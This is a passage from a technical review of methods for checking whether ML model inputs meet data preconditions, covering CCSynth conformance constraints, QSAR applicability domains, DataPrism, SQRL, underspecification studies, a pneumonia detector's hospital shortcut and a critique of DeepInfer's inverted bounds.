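The proof that these projections are the best possible holds exactly only if every feature has a mean of zero. Subtracting each feature's mean first meets this condition.

With n rows and m features, building the matrix takes time proportional to n·m², and finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to m³. The matrix is a running sum over rows, so the program can read one row at a time or split the work between machines, and it needs memory only for m² numbers. CCSynth took a few seconds on tables with up to six million rows and about 40 columns.

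A row's overall score is the weighted sum of its scores on each constraint. In the three-row table, the low-variance component has a weight of 0.60 and the other 0.40. The point (0, 4) completely breaks the low-variance constraint and satisfies the other, so its overall score is 0.60. The weights fall slowly as σ grows, so in a table with 40 columns on similar scales, a row that completely breaks only the tightest constraint might score 0.04. A threshold that works for one table may therefore be useless for another. The weights also depend on units, since switching a column from minutes to hours divides its σ by 60.

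A single set of constraints can be very loose if groups of rows follow different trends. CCSynth therefore splits the table by each categorical column that has at most 50 distinct values and learns separate constraints for each value. In the paper's small flight example, the difference between the clock times and the duration is between −2 and 0 minutes for May, and between 0 and 5 minutes for June. A row with a category that never occurred in training gets the maximum score of 1, whatever its numbers are. Every flight with a new airline or airport would therefore trigger an alarm, as the unfamiliar but valid location "GER" did in the booking example.

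The constraints are not always easy to interpret. On the real flight data, CCSynth found that 0.7·arrival − 0.7·departure − 0.14·duration − 0.07·distance is close to zero. Fariha and colleagues explain this as a combination of two familiar relations. Arrival time minus departure time equals the duration, and the duration is about 0.12 minutes per mile, a speed of 500 miles per hour. Their separate tool, ExTuNe, estimates which features are responsible for a violation.

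### The flight-delay experiment

To test whether constraint violations accompany prediction errors, Fariha and colleagues used 2008 flight records. They trained a linear regression on daytime flights to predict arrival delay, and computed constraints on the same rows without the delay column. The training set had 5.4 million rows and the test set had 0.4 million.

| Flights | Average violation | Mean absolute error (minutes) |
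|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| New daytime flights | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| Overnight flights | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| Mixture | 8.87% | 38.60 |

The constraints clearly separated the two kinds of flight, and the model's error was more than four times as large on overnight flights as on the others. The table records clock times without an arrival date, so for a flight that lands after midnight, arrival time minus departure time is 1,440 minutes too small. In the paper's example, a flight that leaves at 22:30, lands at 06:10 and lasts 458 minutes has a projection of −1,438. As with b in the doubling example, the training data only weakly determined the coefficient on this quantity, and a coefficient of 0.04 would shift the prediction for an overnight flight by almost an hour.

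The test was easy, though, because Fariha and colleagues defined overnight flights as those whose arrival time is earlier than their departure time. The one-line rule "arrival is later than departure" would therefore have separated the groups perfectly. CCSynth did find the relation without being given it, but the paper doesn't compare it with any other detector on this task. The mixture adds little evidence, because both of its figures are what one would expect from a blend with about 32% overnight flights, given the results for the two pure groups.

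Nearly all the overnight flights could have violated some constraint even though their average violation was only 27.68%, because a flight that completely breaks one constraint adds only that constraint's weight to its score. The team also ranked 1,000 flights from the mixture by their violation. All those with high violations had large errors, but so did a few with low violations, which the constraints missed. The paper plots these results but gives no counts or alarm threshold, so readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

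### Recognizing people and measuring drift

In the second experiment, fifteen people lay down, sat, stood, walked and ran while motion sensors at six places on the body produced 36 numerical features. Fariha and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to identify the person from data recorded while the person was lying, sitting or standing. They then mixed walking and running data into the test set in growing proportions. Average violation and the loss of accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.99.

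That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because each point in the comparison is a mixture of the same two kinds of data, and average violation and average accuracy both change steadily with the proportions. Once walking and running data differ from the rest in both measures, a correlation near 1 is almost guaranteed. The experiment shows that constraints can detect a change of activity that harms the classifier, but not that they can identify the individual rows it gets wrong. When the team also added walking and running data to the training set, the constraints loosened, the classifier performed better, and the correlation was 0.82.

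In the sensor data, running data scored 0.71 against constraints learned from standing, but standing data scored 0 against constraints learned from running. Readings from running vary so much that the learned bounds are wide, and readings from a person standing still fall within them. A monitor built from running data would therefore raise no alarm on standing data, even if the model could not handle it.

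The average violation across a batch measures drift, the gradual change of data over time. Fariha and colleagues started with each person doing one activity, then switched the participants to another activity one at a time. CCSynth's score rose as more people switched. A baseline using weighted principal components did not detect the change because it modeled the activities of the group as a whole, whereas CCSynth had separate constraints for each person.

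They then compared CCSynth with two other methods, PCA-SPLL and CD, on 16 synthetic datasets with known drift. Like CCSynth, PCA-SPLL keeps the low-variance components, but it discards the others and has no separate constraints for categories. CD, which they tested in two versions, keeps only the high-variance components. CCSynth's curves followed the true drift on all 16 datasets. PCA-SPLL missed the drift on three, and both versions of CD were too sensitive to noise. Every method's output was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the test compares the shapes of the curves and doesn't show whether any method would raise an alarm at the right moment.

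Splitting the rows by class gave CCSynth its advantage on the three datasets where PCA-SPLL failed. In one of them, the classes move but the points as a whole look much the same, so detecting the drift requires knowing each row's class. In many deployments, the class is what the model is supposed to predict, so this result does not apply to a monitor that has only the inputs.

Yang and Meliou (2023) later used constraint violations to choose between models in *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift*. Their method DiffFair trains separate models for a majority and a minority group, then sends each new row to the model whose training data constraints the row violates least, without using the person's group membership. Their second method, ConFair, trains one model and gives more weight to rows that satisfy the constraints of their own group. Both methods improved fairness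 on seven real datasets, and ConFair had the greater practical effect. Yang and Meliou also used density estimates to tighten the constraints, since the original bounds can enclose large regions with no data.

### The applicability domain of chemical models

Chemists use models called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships) to predict properties of a substance, such as toxicity, from numerical descriptors of its molecules. The set of substances for which a model is reliable is its applicability domain. According to the OECD (2023), its chemicals committees agreed in November 2004 on principles for validating these models. The third requires a defined domain because, as the OECD explains, such models can give reliable predictions only for limited types of structures, properties and mechanisms.

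In the European Union, a company may use a model's result instead of a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, among other conditions, under the rules reproduced in REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*. This legal requirement is a data precondition in the strict sense, and it is more direct than anything in the AI Act articles discussed earlier.

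A common way to check the domain is to compute the leverage of the new substance,

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X is the training table and x is the new row. In linear regression, h has a clear meaning, because the variance of the prediction at x, due to noise in the training labels, is proportional to it. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, give the usual warning limit as 3p/n, where n is the number of training substances and p the number of model parameters. Since the average leverage in training is p/n, the limit is three times the average. *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* specifies that p is the number of descriptors plus one, the extra parameter being the constant term.

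Leverage and conformance constraints look different but depend on the same components. Suppose that X has m descriptors, each with its mean subtracted, and a column of ones. Along the axes of the principal components, XᵀX becomes a diagonal matrix with entries n, nσ₁², nσ₂² and so on up to nσₘ². Inverting it replaces each entry with its reciprocal. If x lies zₖ standard deviations from the mean along component k, the formula becomes

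h = (1 + z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ²)/n.

Each zₖ is a distance divided by σₖ, so the same distance adds much more to the sum of squares along a low-variance component. In the three-row table, moving one unit from the mean along the low-variance component adds 47.5, compared with 0.7 along the other. The leverage of (0, 4) is about 127, well above the warning limit of 3. The sum of squares is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data after allowing for variances and correlations.

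The two checks can still disagree. A row exceeds the leverage limit when its sum of squares is above 3m + 2. A row that differs from the mean along only one component must be more than 2.8σ away to exceed the limit when there are two features, 4.1σ when there are five and 10.5σ when there are 36. With CCSynth, the same row violates a constraint beyond 4σ however many features there are, although the violated constraint then has a small weight. A row that is 3σ from the mean along every one of 36 components passes all the conformance constraints, but its leverage is far above the limit.

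#### Whether flagged substances are predicted worse

Sahigara and colleagues tested several domain checks on two neural networks, numbered 2 and 5, that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. Each network used five descriptors and 378 training compounds. The two test sets contained 95 compounds from the same source as the training data (CAESAR) and 108 from elsewhere (EPI Suite). The table gives the typical error on flagged compounds minus the error on accepted ones, which should be positive for a useful check. The networks' overall error on the CAESAR test compounds was about 0.6.

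| Check | Share flagged | Model 2, CAESAR | Model 2, EPI Suite | Model 5, CAESAR | Model 5, EPI Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 5–6% | −0.17 | +0.16 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| Distance to the five nearest neighbours | 2–10% | +0.03 | +0.94 | +0.53 | +0.31 |
| Convex hull | 17–29% | −0.05 | +0.37 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Density estimate | 29–44% | +0.16 | +0.37 | +0.06 | +0.46 |

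The Mahalanobis distance, which was used here in place of leverage, did badly. In three of the four tests, the networks predicted the flagged compounds better than the accepted ones. Each test flagged only five or six compounds, so chance may explain some of this. Also, the theory behind leverage is for linear regression, and these networks are not linear. Nearest neighbours did better with the distance measure shown in the table, but two other distance measures gave negative results for Model 5 on the CAESAR compounds, where they flagged only one or two. The density estimate gave positive differences throughout, but it rejected up to 44% of the compounds.

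The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. Fariha and colleagues argue that it follows the training data too closely. If the rows are (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30), the hull is a line segment that excludes (5, 50), even though that point continues the trend. Conformance constraints accept (5, 50), but they give (10, 100) a violation score of about 0.23 because it lies too far along the high-variance component. This is a false alarm under the definition of unsafe inputs, because every linear function that fits the three rows gives the same output at (10, 100).

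Leverage is still regularly used. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* requires a compound to pass both a leverage check and a range check on every descriptor. The software library described in *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers eleven domain checks, including leverage. But no method is universally accepted. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that about 37% of the thyroid disruption models it covered did not explicitly define a domain.

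Other sciences have tried to give the threshold a firmer basis than three times an average. Environmental scientists who predict maps from scattered measurements use an "area of applicability". *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) explains that the limit of this area comes from cross-validation, in which a modeller repeatedly holds back part of the data and measures the error on it. A new place is inside the area if it differs from the training data no more than the held-back places did. When the researchers restricted predictions to this area, the cross-validated accuracy came closer to the map's true accuracy. In materials science, *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses a density estimate and picks the cutoff that best separates candidates labelled as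 inside or outside the domain.

### Relations that linear constraints miss

Linear constraints and leverage both fail when the features are related by a curve. Points on a circle of radius 1 have a σ of 0.71 in every direction, so the 4σ bounds extend to 2.8 and the centre, which is unlike every training point, gets a violation score of zero.

*phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on the Mahalanobis distance. The distance worked very well for points scattered along a line but failed for points around a distorted circle. It also failed on ten-dimensional data in which one feature was constant, where the ideal detector would flag any row with a different value. The paper attributes this last failure to the number of dimensions. The zero variance may also be a cause, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the pseudo-inverse, a common substitute,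 ignores the constant direction. CCSynth's rule for σ = 0 avoids this problem.

Fariha and colleagues reply that their method extends to curves through kernel functions, which perform the same analysis as if the table contained many extra nonlinear features. On the circle, for example, x² + y² is always 1, so a linear constraint on the squared features would describe it exactly. They did not test this extension. Standard kernel methods need a matrix with one row and column for every training example, which is impractical for millions of examples. Adding all squares and products to the table instead would turn 40 features into 860 and make the eigenvector step take about 10,000 times as much computation.

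More flexible detectors can learn the curve from the data. In tests by Krumbiegel and colleagues, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, clearly beat the simpler methods, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of training rows. Autoencoders, networks trained to compress and then reconstruct an input, also did well when the team applied the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. However, the circle required a wider middle layer than the constant feature did, so someone has to choose the right width without knowing the shape of the data. Neither method produces a formula an engineer can read.

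*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents based on large language models to propose relations between columns and express them in a form that a program can check on every row. One relation requires a column to equal another column's distance from 0.5, a V-shaped relation that no linear constraint can express. Another lists which support channels are possible for each combination of subscription plan and issue severity. These relations are meant to make artificial tables realistic, so a model trained on the real table does not necessarily depend on them.

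The basic method cannot handle images or text. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the eigenvector step would take about 50 billion times as long as it does for 40 features. The individual numbers also have no stable meaning, because moving an object slightly changes many pixels but not what the picture shows. Text has no numerical columns until a program creates them. Krumbiegel and colleagues note that, for such inputs, people often compute distances on the smaller set of features that a neural network's early layers produce.

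### Constraints that the model may not use

Even a perfect description of the training data would not reveal which relations matter to the model. For example, the flight records all come from 2008. If the year column stays in the table, its σ is zero, its constraint gets the highest possible weight, and every flight from 2009 violates it. The alarm is justified by the definition of unsafe inputs, because training data from a single year cannot determine the coefficient for the year. But in practice, many fitting procedures set that coefficient to zero, and the model would then handle a flight on 1 January 2009 as well as one on the day before. The experiment could not have revealed this problem because the test flights also came from 2008.

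Fariha and colleagues accept such false alarms in exchange for a method that needs no access to the model. They argue that caution is preferable when nobody knows what the model learned, and that a feature that is irrelevant today may later start to affect the true answer. The second point is correct, but it concerns a future change in the world and does not make today's alarms more accurate. An operator who gets an alarm for every flight in January will probably switch the monitor off.

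Their reply about nonlinear models has a similar gap. They point out that linear relations between features persist even when a model transforms the features in complicated ways, so a violation should still be a warning sign. This is a reason to take alarms seriously for such models, but linear constraints still miss curved relations. Their evidence for predicting errors comes from a linear regression and a logistic regression, both linear in the features.

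## Checking which regularities the model relies on

We can test whether a model relies on a conformance constraint by changing an input so that it breaks only that constraint, then measuring how much the output changes. If we know the correct label for the changed input, we can also measure the error.

In the flight data, for example, adding an hour to only the arrival time breaks the relation between clock times and duration but keeps the one between duration and distance. Adding an hour to both the arrival time and the duration keeps the first relation but breaks the second.

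### Output change and error

In the doubling example, moving x₂ from 2 to 5 changes the outputs of the three functions by 0, 3 and 4.5. It seems that the first function ignores the doubling rule and the third relies on it most. But other changes to the inputs break the rule by the same amount. Each column below starts from (1, 2) and raises x₂ − 2·x₁ from 0 to 3. The last row is the function that gradient descent finds from zero weights.

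| Function | Output change at (1, 5) | Output change at (−0.5, 2) | Output change at (−0.2, 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3·x₁ | 0 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| 1.5·x₂ | 4.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.6·x₁ + 1.2·x₂ | 3.6 | −0.9 | 0 |

The ranking depends on which feature we change. In the last column, we change only the low-variance component, which is the most literal way to break one constraint and keep the rest. The gradient-descent function's output doesn't change in this test, although it rose by 3.6 at (1, 5). So a single test with no change in output can't rule out that a model relies on a constraint.

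The error is a steadier measure. If the true label is 3·x₁, the four functions overestimate it by 0, 3, 4.5 and 3.6 at each of the three points. At (−0.5, 2), the first function's output changes by 4.5 and is still correct, while the third function's output does not change and is too high by 4.5.

Altered inputs rarely come with labels. An altered flight record, for example, describes a flight that never took place, so it has no recorded delay. Testers therefore often make changes that should not affect the correct answer, such as dimming a photograph, or use real data that already break the constraint.

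### DataPrism: finding which difference causes a failure

Often the evidence is a whole dataset on which a system fails. *DataExposer* (Galhotra, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool, renamed DataPrism in 2022, that compares such a dataset with one on which the system works and intervenes to find the cause. As motivation, the paper cites a study of 112 serious incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud services, where 21% of the bugs came from inconsistent assumptions about data formats.

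The tool treats the system as a black box with a malfunction score between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong predictions. It describes each dataset by "profiles", which include the values a column may take, the share of missing entries and the dependence between two columns. Each profile has a way to measure violations and a transformation that repairs them. The search runs as follows.

1. DataPrism profiles both datasets and keeps the profiles that differ.
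2. It counts how many of these involve each column, and starts with the column that has the most.
3. Among that column's profiles, it picks the one with the highest benefit score, which is the violation multiplied by the share of rows that the repair would change.
4. It repairs the failing dataset in that one respect and runs the system again. If the malfunction score falls, it keeps the repair. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the score is acceptable.
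5. It tries to drop each repair in turn, so that only the necessary ones remain.

In the worked example, a shop trains a classifier to decide which customers should get discounts, and the malfunction score measures bias. The score is 0.75 on the failing data and should be below 0.20. Adding noise to the spending column, to break its dependence on race, lowers the score to 0.35. Adding more rows for women who spend a lot then brings it below 0.20. Neither repair is enough alone, so DataPrism reports both.

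The 2022 version was tested on seven case studies. The table compares it with BugDoc, a debugging tool that tries different configurations, and with group testing, which applies many repairs at once and then splits them into smaller groups to find the useful ones.

| Case | Cause of the failure | DataPrism | BugDoc | Group testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | Labels are 0 and 4 instead of −1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
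| Fairness of income predictions | Income depends on sex | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Heart disease | Height is in inches instead of centimetres | 5 | 100 | Failed |
| Flight delays | Overnight flights break conformance constraints | 5 | 78 | Failed |
| Linking names in Amazon text to a database | Too many rows and overlong text | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| New York open data | Telephone numbers have mixed formats | 8 | 14 | Failed |
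| Records of physicians | Postcodes, counties and states disagree | 30 | 46 | 47 |

The numbers are counts of interventions, each of which requires another run of the system. In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, Wasay reran the published code and confirmed that DataPrism needed the fewest interventions.

The low intervention counts depend on the ranking being right. Galhotra and colleagues built an artificial case in which the true cause ranked 54th. The one-at-a-time search took 54 interventions to find it, and their variant of group testing took nine. DataPrism also needs a dataset that has already caused a failure, and the true cause must be among the profiles it supports.

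Several of the cases are faults in the data's format and reveal little about what a model learned. On the tweets, every prediction counted as wrong because the classifier outputs −1 or 1 while the labels were 0 or 4. Translating the labels lowered the malfunction score from 1.0 to 0.36. The heart-disease case is closer to a data precondition. After height was converted back to centimetres, the model detected 70% of patients with the disease, up from 29%. The flight case is closer still, since DataPrism picked out the constraint violations that Fariha and colleagues had only shown to accompany large errors.

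The income case shows how hard it is to break one relation without weakening others. The repair added noise to the income column, which weakened its dependence on every other column, not only on sex. The unfairness score fell from 0.58 to 0.32, but a classifier trained on noisy incomes learns less about everyone, and that alone could make its predictions for men and women more alike. Similar side effects made group testing fail on the heart-disease data, where the added noise made the classifier worse and hid the benefit of the correct repair.

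### SQRL: counting the rules that predictions break

*Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents SQRL, a tool that checks a model without altering its inputs. SQRL infers rules from the training data and counts how often the model's predictions break them. Each rule sets bounds on a statistic so that 98% of the training data comply. One rule from a driving dataset requires any box labelled "car" to have an aspect ratio between 0.07 and 2.77. A person specifies the general form of the rules and the statistics to use. SQRL then generates every rule of that form and computes the bounds. In most of the tasks, it also discards rules whose bounds differ too much on separate validation data.

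Such rules concern the output as well as the input, so they are mostly postconditions. A model may follow a rule for an unrelated reason. If it breaks one, either it failed to learn a regularity in its training data or it is being used on data where that regularity no longer applies.

| Task | Model | Rules generated | Rules checked | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease from patient records | FT-Transformer | 292,129 | 400 | 26,083 |
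| Image classification | ResNet-34 | 73,032 | 340 | 7,716 |
| Detecting objects in rainy streets | EfficientPS | 252 | 252 | 8,108 |
| Filling gaps in medical time series | SAITS | 35 | 35 | 157,772 |
| Sentiment of financial news | FinBERT | 7,878 | 158 | 578 |

The paper's figures of up to 300,000 rules and up to 158,000 violations come from different tasks. The task with the most violations has only 35 rules, but each applies to a large number of filled-in values. Even perfect values would break some rules, because every rule excludes 2% of the training data.

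For heart disease, each batch of 4,096 predictions broke an average of 389 of the 400 rules. These rules bound the F1 score of a statement such as "smokers have heart disease" across a batch. The bounds are narrow because that score varies little between large batches. A classifier replaces uncertain labels with its best guess for each patient, which may shift the score outside the bounds even if no individual prediction is absurd. The number of violations therefore doesn't measure how serious they are.

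Naik and colleagues also used the rules to correct the models during testing, without any labels. The penalty for a broken rule is the distance between the statistic and its bound, capped at 1. To reduce the average penalty over all the rules, the method adjusts only the model's batch-normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network.

| Task | Fall in violations | Performance before | Performance after |
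|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (AUC, %) | 38.1% | 80.10 | 80.12 |
| Image classification (accuracy, %) | 22.2% | 80.47 | 80.51 |
| Object detection (mean average precision, %) | 31.4% | 25.49 | 27.01 |
| Medical time series (mean squared error × 1,000) | 68.7% | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Financial sentiment (accuracy, %) | 15.7% | 84.02 | 86.08 |

Violations were bound to fall because the method minimizes them directly. Performance is the better test, and it improved clearly on three of the five tasks. Even on those three, the rules may explain only part of the improvement. Tent, which makes a model's predictions more confident and uses no rules, matched the method's accuracy on both images and financial news. On the time series, another method without rules achieved most of the improvement, cutting the error to 5.6, while removing only 12.7% of the violations.

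### Models that differ only in their random seed

The three functions in the doubling example fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) looks for the same problem in models of practical size. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can return many models that score about equally on held-out data but behave differently on other data.

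One of their simple examples is an epidemic. In its early days, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second.

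The team retrained neural networks with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights and other random choices. They confirmed that the resulting models scored similarly on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs altered or selected to probe one kind of behaviour.

Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images was more accurate, averaging 55.5% on pixelated images, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 0.8 points on those images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered images.

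The language experiment measured how similar a model judged "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" to be, then replaced "woman" with "man" and measured again. The difference between the two scores shows whether the model associates the profession with a gender. Across 100 versions of the language model BERT, from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tunings each, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All of the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the main task, so the task didn't require the stereotype.

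The result was less clear for ten copies of a skin condition model. They varied more within some skin types than overall, but the small number of pictures in each group could explain most of that variation. Ten copies of an eye disease model gave stronger evidence, since they differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test images.

These models are older and smaller than current ones, so the size of the differences may not carry over. The experiments do establish that a good held-out score is little evidence of which regularities a model uses, and that testing one copy isn't enough to determine which ones another copy uses.

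### A pneumonia detector that used the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

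About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network had AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733. A separate network could identify the source of nearly every NIH and Mount Sinai image. It partly used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

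That network's success shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. To test whether it did, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
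|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, the networks performed almost equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. As the hospital became more informative, they did better on familiar hospitals but not on the Indiana data. Those data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain, but the gaps between the last two columns are statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

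Later work on COVID-19 found similar behaviour. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Removing the obvious cues may not prevent this, as *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks could still exploit differences between data sources after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

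### Impossible inputs

Interventions can create inputs that could never occur. If we move only the arrival time of a 60-minute flight an hour later, the record shows 120 minutes between take-off and landing but still gives the duration as 60. A model's output for this record may be extreme, but that matters in practice only if a clock error or a faulty export can produce the same record. Similarly, if we paint over the metal token in an X-ray, the output may change because the token is gone or because the network has never seen a painted patch.

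A milder form of the problem affects tests that look realistic. D'Amour and colleagues studied models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, so a model can learn from which blood tests were ordered and when, as well as from the results. The researchers shifted each patient's records to another time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the models' scores spread further apart. Even when two models differed only in their random seed, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients or at different times.

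But D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies during the day and that the removed tests contain real medical information. Some of the lost accuracy may come from withholding this useful evidence. In a preliminary experiment that avoids part of this problem, a model retrained without the time of day did equally well on ordinary held-out data, so the original models did not need to depend on it.

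Zech and colleagues avoided impossible inputs because every image in their five training sets was a real X-ray and only the mix of images changed. This kind of test requires retraining the model for each suspected cue, and it examines the training procedure instead of the deployed model. If the choice of cue depends on the random seed, the deployed model may rely on a cue that the retrained copies ignore.

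## Estimating preconditions by inverting the network: DeepInfer

Ahmed and colleagues' tool, DeepInfer, derives preconditions from the weights of the network to be deployed, which determine its output for every input. Neither conformance constraints nor tests on retrained copies use those weights. DeepInfer starts with a condition on the output and works backwards through the layers to a lower bound on each input feature. Ahmed and colleagues see deriving preconditions from the weights as an advantage over CCSynth, which gives the same constraints for every model trained on the same table.

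### From an output score to bounds on features

A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each result. DeepInfer reverses these operations, starting with the last layer.

1. The user chooses a postcondition. In the experiments, it was a score of at least 0.95.
2. DeepInfer inverts the activation function. The sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, has the inverse ln(n/(1 − n)), so 0.95 becomes 2.944. A linear activation leaves the number as it is. For a ReLU, the rule keeps the number and adds a second bound, meant to ensure that the unit is on.
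3. It multiplies the result by the pseudo-inverse of W and then subtracts b. This gives one number per input of the layer, which DeepInfer treats as a lower bound on that input.
4. These bounds become the postcondition of the layer before, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the features.

Only square matrices can have an ordinary inverse, and most layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so the usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse. If many inputs would produce the required values, it returns the one closest to zero. If none would, it returns an input that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

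Ahmed and colleagues call the result a weakest precondition and write it in Dijkstra's notation.

### The rule on a single unit

A network with one unit and two features is enough to test whether that name is accurate. Suppose the requirement is sigmoid(2·x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) ≥ 0.95. Inverting the sigmoid gives 2·x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 2.944, so the exact condition is 2·x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.444.

The published rule instead uses the pseudo-inverse of the weights (2, −1), which is (0.4, −0.2), found by dividing each weight by 2² + (−1)² = 5. Multiplying by 2.944 gives 1.178 and −0.589, and subtracting the bias of 0.5 from each gives x₁ ≥ 0.678 and x₂ ≥ −1.089. The last column of the table shows the result if we reverse the second inequality.

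| Input | Score | Published rule | x₁ ≥ 0.678 and x₂ ≤ −1.089 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 0.87 | Accepts | Rejects |
| (1, 5) | 0.08 | Accepts | Rejects |
| (1, −2) | 0.99 | Rejects | Accepts |
| (2, 0) | 0.99 | Accepts | Rejects |

The published rule accepts two inputs whose scores are too low, so it is not a sufficient precondition. It also rejects (1, −2), which scores 0.99, so it is not necessary either.

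The condition fails partly because the rule propagates "≥" back to every feature, regardless of the sign of its weight. The weight on x₂ is negative, so the score falls as x₂ rises, and the condition on x₂ should be an upper bound. Reversing the second inequality makes the condition sufficient, because every accepted input then scores at least 0.95, but the condition still rejects good inputs such as (2, 0).

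Another problem is that the pseudo-inverse returns only one of many solutions. The inputs that score exactly 0.95 form a sloping line, and (0.678, −1.089) is one point on it. Another point on the line, (1.222, 0), would give different but equally justified bounds. Separate bounds on x₁ and x₂ cannot describe a sloping line, because the smallest acceptable x₁ depends on x₂.

The rule is still somewhat informative in this example. If both features are spread evenly between −3 and 3, 56% of the inputs that pass it score at least 0.95, compared with 20% of those that fail. Most of this difference comes from the bound on x₁, which is in the correct direction.

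### Further problems in larger networks

The published rule has a third error: it subtracts the bias after multiplying by the pseudo-inverse instead of before. The single-unit example does not reveal this error, since the resulting point still lies on the line, but only because the weights 2 and −1 happen to add up to one.

In larger layers, the published order may not be computable. The paper's worked example has eight features and layers of twelve, eight and one units. Its second layer has twelve inputs but only eight biases, so step 3 would subtract a list of eight numbers from a list of twelve. Subtracting the bias first would avoid this, since the layer has eight outputs, one for each bias.

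Approximation is again a problem when a layer has more outputs than inputs. Suppose two units both compute x, and the next layer requires at least 1 from the first and at least 3 from the second. The pseudo-inverse returns x = 2, which violates the second bound. Hidden sigmoid units are also a problem, because the bounds passed back to them can be negative, like −1.089, or above 1, and the inverse of the sigmoid is undefined for such numbers.

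In a network with one sigmoid output, even an exact precondition would separate strong "yes" predictions from all others, but users want to separate right predictions from wrong ones. A score near 1 means "yes" and a score near 0 means "no". A diabetes model that gives a healthy patient 0.02 is therefore confident and right, but the prediction violates the postcondition.

Running the network and reading its confidence score would also give the same answer. Ahmed and colleagues reject that option because confidence scores are often badly calibrated, so predictions with a score of 0.95 may not be right 95% of the time. But a bound derived from the score has the same weakness. The bounds could still help show which features matter, or be used to check an input before running the model.

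### Turning violations into a verdict

DeepInfer compares violation counts with a threshold, so a single violation isn't enough to reject an input. To set the threshold V, it checks the validation data against the bounds, counts how often each feature violates its bound, and averages those counts over the features. It then counts each feature's violations in the new data. L is the number of features whose count is above V, and M is the number whose count is at or below V. A fixed decision tree then gives the label.

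| Condition | Label |
|---|---|
| L = 0 | Correct |
| L < V < M | Correct |
| M < V < L | Incorrect |
| L = V = M | Uncertain |

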